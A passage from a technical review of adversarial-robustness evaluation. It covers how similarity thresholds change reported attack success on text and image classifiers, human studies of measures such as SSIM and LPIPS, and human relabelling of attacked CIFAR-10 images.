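For MNLI, the comparison with checks removed starts from 14.3 instead of 14.8. Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR, but just missed the target on Yelp at 3.94. The altered texts also became harder to spot. Judges asked whether an MR review was real or computer-altered were right 58.8 per cent of the time, down from 69.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

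The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success, and the grammar check caused almost none. On IMDB, removing the word threshold brought success back above TextFooler's own level, even with the sentence threshold at 0.98. This is probably because IMDB reviews average 215 words, and a few odd substitutions barely change the sentence similarity score of a text that long. Length can't fully explain the result, because the sentence threshold reduced success more on MR than on SNLI, where the sentences are much shorter.

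Stricter checks also leave fewer examples for adversarial training. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts from 9,595 training reviews, and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT measurably harder to attack over five training runs, although Jin and colleagues had reported a gain from training on TextFooler's examples.

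### Where a threshold starts to matter

Morris and colleagues attacked a single kind of classifier, so their figures can't show whether a threshold changes which defence looks better. *ProTransformer* (2024) tests this on a small scale. Its defence alters a language model's attention layers to give less weight to words with outlying internal representations. The table shows TextFooler's success rate, in per cent, on news articles against a compact model related to BERT, with and without the defence.

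| Minimum word similarity | Undefended | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.3 | 55.7 | 30.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 47.3 | 30.6 |
| 0.7 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| 0.9 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 4.2 |

The order is the same at every threshold, but most of the defence's advantage disappears at the one Morris and colleagues chose. Anyone reading only the bottom row would conclude that the defence has little effect.

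The sentence threshold behaved differently. Between 0.2 and 0.6 it made no difference to either model, and at 0.8 it weakened the attack by 0.2 points. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found something similar with an attack, adapted from TextFooler, that tries to lower the confidence a chatbot states in its answers. On medical exam questions, halving the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 brought mostly marginal gains. Because the attack targeted stated confidence, this result is only weak evidence about misclassification, but it is consistent with the idea that a low threshold has little effect because the attack's other rules already exclude nearly everything the threshold would reject. A small effect, like that of SSIM ≥ 0.7 on images, may therefore mean only that the threshold is in a range where changing it makes little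 difference.

### Better search or looser rules?

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack, GeneticAttack: 95.8 against 70.0 per cent on SNLI, and 99.7 against 97.0 per cent on IMDB. GeneticAttack searches by keeping a pool of altered texts, combining the most promising ones and adding random changes. TextFooler searches differently, but it also required a word similarity of only 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75, so its lead could have come from either the search method or the looser threshold.

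Morris and colleagues separated the two by running both searches under the same constraints, on 1,000 MR reviews.

| Constraints | Greedy search (TextFooler) | Genetic search | Queries per text, greedy | Queries per text, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

(TextFooler's success rate is given as 91.1 per cent here and 86.6 in the earlier comparison.) The genetic search had a higher success rate under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. The test is slightly indirect because that lead was on other datasets and classifiers. The margin under strict constraints is also only about a dozen texts, which could be chance. Even so, changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

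That lesson applies directly to images. If two papers report attacks on the same defence under different SSIM thresholds, their success rates don't show which attack is better.

### Why words differ from pixels

The size of the drop carries over much less well. An image attacker whose result just misses a threshold can often shrink every pixel change slightly and try again, but a text attacker can't partly replace a word. Suppose eight words in a review have ten acceptable replacements each. Counting the option of leaving a word alone, the attacker can choose among 11⁸ versions, or about 214 million. If a stricter threshold leaves one replacement for each of four words, only 2⁴ = 16 versions remain, including the original.

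TFAdjusted's query count suggests something like this happened. MR reviews average 20 words, and ranking the words takes about one query each, so only around seven of the 27 queries per text were left to try replacements. With so few options, even a crude search should miss little, and the genetic search's small gain also suggests this. BERT probably resists most single-word swaps from that synonym list. Morris and colleagues leave open how it would handle paraphrases of whole sentences.

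TFAdjusted also applied the constraints during the search, so when it rejected a replacement, it tried others. Its success rates should therefore be a tighter lower bound on what an attacker could achieve than PGD's filtered rates. They may still understate it, because a greedy search might begin with the swap that lowers confidence most, use up nearly all the change the sentence threshold permits, and leave no room for two milder swaps that together would have fooled the classifier.

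Unlike a small change to an image's pixels, a changed word is always noticeable to a reader who sees both versions, so a text threshold can protect only the meaning or the label. Morris and colleagues chose the meaning, which is the stricter of the two. In one unfavourable review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT reclassified the review as favourable with 86.6 per cent confidence. Most readers would probably still label the altered review unfavourable, but TFAdjusted found no permitted way to attack the original text and recorded a failure.

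### Successes that strict thresholds miss

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) used human ratings to measure how many successful attacks preserved the text's meaning. For each attack and dataset, five annotators rated up to 100 pairs of original and altered texts from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning, and a pair passed if its average was at least 2.5. Multiplying the attack success rate by the share of pairs that passed gives a human-corrected success rate. The table shows this rate for TextFooler with its usual sentence network, USE, and with SPE, a replacement that Herel and colleagues built from seven small classifiers trained on labelled text. The figures are percentages.

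| Texts | USE, reported | USE, corrected | SPE, reported | SPE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4 | 20.4 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1 | 27.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4 | 41.5 | 89.0 | 61.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 | 7.2 | 87.4 | 36.7 |

TextFooler's reported rates were badly inflated, as Morris and colleagues had said. TFAdjusted's reported rates were close to the corrected ones, but its corrected rate never exceeded 11.8 per cent with any sentence network. On film reviews, TextFooler, the looser attack, therefore found several times as many meaning-preserving texts as TFAdjusted. If these annotators are right, a classifier that seems to withstand TFAdjusted on nearly nine reviews in ten fails on at least four in ten. But their standard was more lenient, because they judged whether meanings were "similar", the wording that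 Morris and colleagues distrust, and were told to ignore typos and bad grammar.

SPE's results suggest that the similarity measure itself is part of the problem. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, but only 0.89 when "tasty" replaces "good" in the same sentence. No threshold on USE can accept the second pair and reject the first. SPE scores the pairs 0.63 and 0.95. Some of its training data came from film and Yelp reviews, which may have inflated its results on those two datasets, but it also did better on tweets.

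### How many altered texts are invalid

The often-repeated figure that about 90 per cent of adversarial texts are invalid comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which attacked classifiers on five language tasks to build a benchmark called AdvGLUE. According to its abstract, these texts changed the original meaning or misled human annotators, and *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim almost unchanged. However, the benchmark's own breakdown shows that most of the rejected texts were discarded before any person saw them.

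For word-level attacks on film-review sentences, the first filter removed 61.5 per cent of the successful texts because they didn't also fool two other classifiers. The second removed 16.0 per cent, mainly because the attack had changed more than 15 per cent of the words. Failing either filter doesn't show that a text no longer fit its original label. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text. Another 8.1 per cent of the original total failed because fewer than four annotators agreed, and 3.9 per cent because the majority chose a different label from the original. The annotators rejected 12 of every 100 successful texts, or a little over half of those they saw. Across the five tasks, they rejected 53 to 71 per cent of the texts they saw.

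Even those shares may overstate the damage attacks do. The annotators' majority vote matched the official label on only 85 per cent of unaltered MNLI sentences. The first filter may also have favoured invalid texts, since a text whose true label has changed should "fool" all three classifiers.

On the film-review sentences, annotators rejected 63 per cent of the TextFooler texts they saw, which makes the 92 per cent label agreement that Jin and colleagues reported look optimistic. If only the other 37 per cent of TextFooler's successes on MR were valid, its success rate there would still be about 32 per cent, three times TFAdjusted's. Annotators rejected only 22 per cent of the texts they saw from attacks that used misspellings, such as a zero in place of the letter "o". Most people can still read such words easily, even though the changes are easy to spot.

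## Human studies of whether similarity scores match what people see

A similarity threshold, such as Hameed and György's SSIM of 0.7, is meaningful only to the extent that the underlying measure agrees with human judgment. Five studies have compared pixel distances, SSIM and other measures with people's answers, but they asked different questions. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people which label fits an altered image. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for the point at which people first notice a change. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tested whether people notice a change at a glance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) showed people the altered image next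 to the original and had them rate the damage. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an image looks modified without showing them the original.

| Study | People | Images | Task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 399 | MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs | Choose one of ten labels for a single image | Label |
| Sen and colleagues | 42, after excluding 26 | 3 ImageNet photographs, each changed in 10 ways | Strengthen a change until it is just noticeable | Visibility |
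| *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* | Online workers, 14,000 answers | 2,800 pairs from ImageNet-100 | Say whether two briefly shown images are the same | Visibility |
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 | 360 altered versions of 12 ImageNet photographs | Rate the damage from 1 to 5 beside the original | Quality |
| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 | 2,966 ImageNet photographs and versions altered by six attacks | Rate how real or modified a single image looks | Visibility without the original |

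Hameed and György's threshold is meant to preserve an image's label, and only Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still gave altered images the same label. The other four studies bear on this indirectly, because a change can be obvious without affecting the label. For example, a grey veil over a photograph of a ship is visible to everyone and may look terrible, but people would still recognize the ship.

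### Labels at a fixed pixel distance

Sharif and colleagues showed different groups of participants different versions of the same pictures. Some people labelled the originals, others labelled adversarial images that fooled a network but weren't designed to fool people, and the rest labelled images designed to fool both. If two groups label a picture and its altered version differently, the alteration must have affected people's judgment. Matching labels are weaker evidence that the versions look alike, because people can give the same label to pictures that look quite different.

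The table shows how often people chose the correct label, in per cent. L0 is the number of changed pixels.

| Dataset and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 of about 4 to 5 per cent of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible to make the network misread them and hoping that people would too. People were confident in their wrong answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale. In all three rows, images at about the same distance from their originals could either keep or lose their label, so a small Lp distance does not guarantee that two images look alike.

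These limits are large, however. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is six times the limit that *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by experiment because they found no published human evidence for any L2 limit. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller limits, so their results don't show that attacks at 8/255 change the labels people give.

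The CIFAR-10 rows also contain a test of SSIM, although the paper doesn't present them that way. In the L∞ experiment, both sets of images came from PGD, with an extra adjustment after each step that raised SSIM in the set meant to keep its labels and lowered it in the set meant to lose them. At the same L∞ distance, people's accuracy was 79 per cent on the first set and 36 per cent on the second. This is good evidence that SSIM carries information about labels that L∞ lacks. It doesn't help in choosing between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, because the paper reports no SSIM scores for the two sets.

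### The point at which people notice a change

Sen and colleagues object that people notice a change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would relabel it, and that Sharif and colleagues tried only three norms. Sen and colleagues' experiment can rule out every Lp norm at once. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. They could return to the original to compare. If a measure matches human vision, it should place all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph at the same distance from the original.

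L1 and L∞ distances did not match what people saw. For an image of a panda, the median L1 distance at which people noticed a change was about 8,900 for coloured dots on 96 scattered pixels and about 1,070,000 for a one-step gradient attack, a ratio of 120. For an image of a cat, people noticed a change to a large central square at an L∞ distance of 12 brightness levels out of 255, but noticed a change to a small rectangle only at 35.

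To cover the remaining norms, suppose a change alters $s$ pixel values by the same amount $a$. Its Lp distance is

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two such changes with equal $s$ should therefore become noticeable at equal $a$, whatever $p$ is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median threshold was 62 brightness levels for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes. Pixel distances ignore location, so no choice of $p$ can explain the difference.

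SSIM failed the same kind of test. Among just-noticeable versions of the panda, SSIM scores differed clearly between those made by a gradient attack and those made by changing every pixel value by the same amount, raising dark values and lowering light ones. Distances between deep embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes in its last layers, also failed. For the macaw, the median embedding distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD.

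The embedding result is weaker evidence against LPIPS than it appears. The embeddings came from Inception v3, the network that PGD had attacked, so a large change in them is expected. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, which compares features position by position at several layers, usually in a different network.

Their standard is also very strict, since it rejects any measure whose value isn't constant across all just-noticeable images. A measure can fail this test and still be useful. When they looked for the best approximation, the pixel 3-norm varied least, ahead of SSIM and the embeddings, though it still varied a lot. That ranking may not hold for attacks in general, because they used only three photographs and mostly artificial changes such as dots and boxes.

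### Where the high correlations come from

Fezza and colleagues report much better agreement. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, and 18 people rated the results in a laboratory on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". They then tested how well 15 image-quality measures and three pixel distances predicted the average ratings. The table gives selected results. Rank correlation compares only the order in which a measure and people rank the images. Linear correlation measures how closely the scores match the ratings after fitting a curve between them.

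| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that quality measures are a solid replacement for Lp distances. Their results support this for L∞, which did far worse than every other measure, but hardly for L2. Only MAD had a higher rank correlation than L2, while 13 quality measures, including SSIM, had lower ones. PSNR tied with L2 because, for images of equal size, it expresses the same squared error on a different scale. PSNR's higher linear correlation must therefore come from the scale and the fitted curve, which also partly account for L2's linear correlation of 0.914.

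The wide range of distortion in the images also makes a high correlation with human ratings easy to get. Fezza and colleagues chose attack strengths to range from invisible changes to heavy damage, and almost any measure that grows with the amount of noise will separate those extremes. An evaluator who uses a threshold needs the measure to be accurate for images near the cut-off, and the correlation is little evidence of that.

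*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and visibility, which has been an important argument for using LPIPS as a limit. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, each for one second, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second. Visibility was the share of "different" answers. For control pairs of identical images, only 4.1 per cent of answers were "different". LPIPS computed with AlexNet tracked visibility best, and even an untrained network's features did better than L2.

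The 0.94 compares averages, however. There were seven attacks at three strengths, which makes 21 groups of about 133 pairs each, and the calculation sets each group's average LPIPS against its share of "different" answers. Suppose that the scores and the human answers agree perfectly about which groups are more visible, but vary independently from image to image within a group. Let $B$ be the variance between groups, $W$ the variance within them and $n$ the number of images averaged. The correlation is then

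$$\frac{B}{B + W/n}.$$

If $W$ is four times $B$, the correlation is 0.20 for single images ($n=1$) and 0.97 for averages of 133. The true single-image correlation for LPIPS may be much higher than 0.20, but a correlation of 0.94 between averages can't establish that. Researchers need averages to set comparable limits for different attacks, which was one of the study's aims, but threshold filtering accepts or rejects images one at a time, so its accuracy depends on the single-image correlation.

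### Recoloured and regenerated images

Fazlija and colleagues made the single-image comparison using six attacks that have no pixel limit. Three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which are image generators, to redraw the photograph so that it fools the classifier. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

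None of the six attacks produced images with an average rating within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, the margin that Fazlija and colleagues had set for calling the two equivalent. Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment. Papers that introduce such attacks often call the results imperceptible.

They then compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with the average rating of each altered image. The last two columns show the measure with the highest rank correlation for each attack. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the published totals.

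| Attack | Kind of change | Average human rating | Ratings per image | Best measure | Its rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.459 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.169 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.149 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.267 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.097 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.135 |

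TOPIQ and PieAPP are quality measures based on neural networks. Only one correlation in the table exceeds 0.3, even though choosing the best of 15 measures after seeing the results inflates the correlations. For SemAdv, SSIM had the weakest correlation of the 15, at 0.071.

Noise in the human data explains some of the low correlations. An average of two people's ratings is too unreliable for any measure to predict closely. But AdvPP had more than ten ratings per image and still had the lowest correlation in the table, so too few ratings can't be the whole explanation.

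Averaging doesn't fully explain the gap between 0.94 and 0.3 either. If it did, the measures should do well on attack averages here too, but ranking the six attacks by average TOPIQ score and by average human rating gives a correlation of only about 0.37. Six attacks are too few for a precise figure, but 0.37 is far below 0.94. Another popular measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of two whole sets of images. It scored NCF as by far the closest to real photographs, although people found NCF's garish colours the easiest to spot.

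Whether similarity scores match what people see therefore depends partly on the kind of change made to the image. Most of the attacks in the earlier studies add noise to pixels, and both human judgments and similarity scores depend on how much noise there is. A recoloured wall may look natural but a recoloured face doesn't, and judging this requires knowing what walls and faces look like.

All 15 measures compare an altered image with its original, which the participants never saw. ACA's images resemble their originals only vaguely, so a low similarity score is correct, but someone who sees only the new image may take it for a real photograph. The low correlations show that similarity scores can't be used to judge whether an image looks modified to people. The correlations are weaker evidence about whether people would notice the changes with both images side by side, and no evidence about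 whether an image kept its label.

Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. It rated 89 to 95 per cent of the images from four attacks as modified, but only 61 per cent of ACA's and 29 per cent of AdvPP's, which were also the images people found hardest. A full run with GPT-4o costs about $5, against about $290 for a human study of one attack, which makes the model attractive as a first screen.

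### Thresholds that err in both directions

An evaluator who wants to know whether an SSIM threshold preserves labels still has little human data to go on, but single examples show how it can fail. Sharif and colleagues take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse that another team had slightly rotated and shifted, which made a network call it a truck. Anyone can see the horse. Nearly every pixel value has changed, the L2 distance is at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4, and SSIM is 0.36. A threshold of 0.7 would reject this valid adversarial image and credit the defence with a success. (PGD with a small L∞ limit can't produce such an image, so the error matters mostly for attacks without a pixel limit.)

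SSIM can rate pictures of different subjects as more similar than a picture and its noisy copy. Sharif and colleagues show two photographs of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, while a noisy copy of one of them scores only 0.77 against its original. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the different animal and reject the noisy copy, and no threshold could do the reverse. They also swap the faces in portraits of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. The swapped portrait scores 0.95, while a noisy copy of the original scores 0.87.

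These pairs were made as demonstrations rather than by attacks, but small edits to digits cause the same problem. The hand-edited MNIST digits that people misread 97 per cent of the time differed from their originals in about 35 of 784 pixels. For a digit with typical MNIST brightness (mean 0.13, standard deviation 0.31), turning 35 black pixels white gives a whole-image SSIM of about 0.78, and turning 35 white pixels black gives about 0.67. The still-legible 3 from Hameed and György's SSIM attack scored 0.58. Any threshold low enough to accept that 3 would also accept edits of this size, which can turn one digit into another. Goodfellow also found an unedited 3 and 7 in MNIST that differ in only 63 pixels.

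The two errors push a defence's reported robustness in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because both depend on how the attack changes images.

Sharif and colleagues point out that combining similarity measures still leaves errors. If an image must pass two tests, a valid image is lost whenever either test wrongly rejects it, and if it must pass only one, an invalid image gets through whenever either test wrongly accepts it. They also suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, which would fit Sen and colleagues' finding that visibility depends on where the change falls. But nobody has an automatic way to set such thresholds, so Sharif and colleagues recommend asking people as well, as researchers already do to remove mislabelled images from a benchmark.

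### Attacks on the measure itself

The errors above are unintentional, but someone who knows how a measure works can also look for its mistakes. They can make images that look identical score as different, or make visibly different images score as the same.

Most published studies alter images so that they look the same as the originals but score as different. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel (about 13/255) that push an image's LPIPS features as far as possible from the original's. On nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images, LPIPS rose above 0.5, which they treat as the point where people can see a difference. That cut-off is doubtful because it comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, which used LPIPS without its fitted weights, so its distances are on a different scale. Ghazanfari and colleagues also judged by eye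 that the changes are nearly invisible. Still, changes this small shouldn't produce distances as large as they found.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, avoided the problem of scale. They took 12,227 cases from Zhang and colleagues' human data where everyone agreed on which of two patches was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer patch slightly until the measure scored the other one as closer. They could reverse the rankings of every measure they tried, both older formulas and neural networks. In one example, PGD reversed LPIPS's ranking with a root-mean-square change of 2.1 brightness levels out of 255. Bending the image slightly to reverse LPIPS's ranking often reversed the rankings of other measures too, so an attacker doesn't need to know which measure is in use.

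An attacker who wants to pass a similarity threshold has no reason to make images score as more different than they look, but an attack could do this by accident. PGD disturbs a classifier's features, and a network-based similarity measure may share some of them. The measure could then assign a large distance to a nearly invisible change, and the filter would discard a valid adversarial image. This is another way filtering can make a defence look more robust than it is.

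A measure that misses a real difference has the opposite effect, and here the attacker does have a motive to exploit the error. If that is the easiest way to succeed within the threshold, the attack's search may well find it, and the evaluator will count images that look nothing like their originals as successful attacks. For LPIPS, the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* is somewhat reassuring, because its correlation of 0.94 covers images from the paper's two LPIPS-constrained attacks. The changes in those images can't have been much more visible on average than their LPIPS scores implied, at least at the strengths tested.

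Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that attackers can also hide differences when other measures are used. They built a filter for sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures that looks up the most similar images in a labelled collection. The attacker changes an unsafe picture by at most 8/255 per pixel so that its closest matches are safe pictures. The filter's accuracy was above 90 per cent with the best existing measures, but fell below 40 per cent with all of them under attack. The filter's task differs from checking an image against its own original, but the attack exposes the flaw that matters for a threshold, because it makes pictures with different content score as similar.

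### Measures trained to resist attack

Adversarial training can make similarity measures more robust, as it does classifiers. To make R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues kept LPIPS's underlying network fixed and retrained only the weights on its features, using patches that an attacker had altered during training. On patches distorted by neural networks, LPIPS agreed with people 83.5 per cent of the time without an attack and 68.4 per cent when an attacker could alter one patch by up to 8/255. R-LPIPS agreed with people 83.0 and 74.8 per cent of the time, respectively. On conventional distortions such as blur, its agreement without an attack was almost four percentage points lower than that of LPIPS.

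R-LPIPS also gave low distances to the images that had pushed LPIPS above 0.5. This is weak evidence in its favour, because retraining the weights can shrink all distances. A second experiment repeated the LPIPS-constrained attacks of *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* on CIFAR-10, but with the limit of 0.5 applied to R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. The best defence's accuracy fell from 9.8 to 0.2 per cent, and Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS makes attacks stronger. However, the new limit may simply allow larger changes, and only a human study could show whether the two limits are equally strict. The researchers describe the changes as invisible but did not test this with other viewers.

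Croce and colleagues start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. To make this robust, they continue training the network so as to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\right\|^2,$$

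where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the network before the extra training. An attacked image should end up with the numbers that the original network gave the clean image. No labels or human ratings are needed.

The extra training improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy, although making a network more robust usually lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which one CLIP network agreed with people about which of two images is closer to a reference, before and after the extra training. NIGHTS consists of synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS is Zhang and colleagues' dataset of distorted patches. The attacker could change the reference by up to 4/255.

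| Network | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |

In the test with unsafe pictures, a robust CLIP network kept 75 per cent accuracy under attack. The BAPPS results are more relevant to similarity thresholds than the NIGHTS results, because BAPPS's noisy and blurred patches are closer to adversarial images than NIGHTS's changes of pose. On BAPPS, the attacker still overturned most of the choices, leaving accuracy at 20.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. As with classifiers, the accuracy figures under attack are upper bounds. Both datasets record which of two images people judged closer to a third, so neither shows where to set a threshold that preserves labels.

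### Measuring movement towards other classes

Projected displacement, proposed by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measures how much a change threatens an image's true label, rather than how similar the two images look. For each image, the method uses training images with other labels to define unsafe directions, along which a large enough change would alter the true label. The threat depends on how far the change moves the image in any of these directions. When an image has many pixels, random noise is almost at right angles to any fixed direction. In a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, the noise typically moves the image along one such direction by only about 1/390 of the noise's L2 length. Heavy noise can therefore count as a smaller threat than a much smaller change towards another class. On ImageNet,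 the measure assigned low threat to noise, blur and compression that kept the label.

This measure is closer to what a label-preserving threshold needs, and it requires no pretrained network that an attacker could fool. It is probably weakest on small local edits. A few strokes can turn one digit into another but move the image only a small part of the way toward most training images of the new digit, so the measure may underrate the change unless the training set contains a close match.

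## Removing images that no longer fit their label from a benchmark

No similarity score reliably shows whether an altered image still fits its label, so an evaluator can ask people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people about altered images for their own CIFAR-10 classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench.

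They were trying to explain an apparent ceiling. After training networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. Even with unlimited training images of perfect quality, the fitted $E$ was 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the remaining 10 per cent were largely images the attack had changed so much that nobody could be expected to give the original label.

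To check, they ran AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255 on all 10,000 test images. Their best network gave the right label for 7,371 and the wrong one for 2,629. (It had misread about 632 of these before any attack, since its clean accuracy is 93.68 per cent.)

### The rule for validity

Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth judge.

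An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one human chose it with high confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues considered a simpler rule, under which an image is invalid only if no judge chooses the original label, but it would keep images that a judge labelled correctly by chance. If four judges guess at random among ten classes, at least one of them is right 34 per cent of the time, while two or more are right only 5 per cent of the time. Real guesses are better than random, because a judge can often tell an animal from a vehicle. If the judges guess among only the six animal classes, the figures rise to 52 and 13 per cent.

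By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, about 284, most human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive"; one was a horse that had come to look like a dog. The other 443 or so were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

Under this rule, an image still counts as valid if one person confidently sees the horse and the other two confidently see a dog. More images would probably have been invalid under a majority vote.

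### Scoring with and without the invalid images

The table shows how treating the 727 images differently changes the network's score. The column for the average judge assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues report the first two rows, and the third follows from their figures.

| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Network | Average human judge | Network as a share of human score |
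|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, with their original labels | 7,371/10,000 = 73.71% | 90.46% | 81.5% |
| Removed from the test | 7,371/9,273 = 79.49% | 96.46% | 82.4% |
| Counted as failed attacks | 8,098/10,000 = 80.98% | 96.72% | 83.7% |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score by almost six points and the estimated human score by six. The network's robust accuracy is therefore considerably closer to perfect, but its distance from the human score and its share of that score hardly change.

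The higher scores are upper bounds on robustness, because nobody attacked the 727 originals again while requiring the altered images to still fit their labels.

The deceptive images could also be scored by what people saw in them. The network gave all 284 the label that most of the judges chose, so these would count as correct. If the ambiguous images were then removed, the network would score 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1 per cent.

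By the published averages, the average judge correctly labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64 per cent. Accuracy was about 14 per cent on the 727 invalid images, not far above chance, and about 83 per cent on the 1,902 valid ones. That amounts to about 626 errors on invalid images and 328 on valid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the human ceiling near 90 per cent to invalid images, but about a third of the errors were on images that are valid by their own rule, so those errors have another cause.

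### Weak points in the labels

The judges worked on the study and knew that the images came from attacks. This need not have biased their choice of class, which they made without seeing the right answer. Their confidence ratings are more of a concern, because one correct answer makes an image valid if the judge marks high confidence, but not if the judge marks low confidence and the other judges are wrong. A cautious judge therefore produces more invalid images than a confident one who gives the same answers. Three people are too few to show how much the total of 727 would vary with other judges. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

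Some of the images may have been hard to read before the attack. The judges' accuracy was about 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so their accuracy on the originals was 85 to 89 per cent, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. The average judge would therefore have misread 300 to 400 of these photographs without any attack. The validity rule doesn't take into account the judges' answers on the originals, so an image that was already unclear can be counted as one the attack made invalid. Counting only images whose originals the judges had recognised would fix this, and the data for it already exist.

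GPT-4 contributed less than a fourth human labeller would have. It correctly labelled 44 per cent of the attacked images, and a prompt that mentioned possible attacks improved its accuracy by about 5 per cent in a preliminary test. A better model might have moved some images from invalid to valid, without making any valid image invalid.

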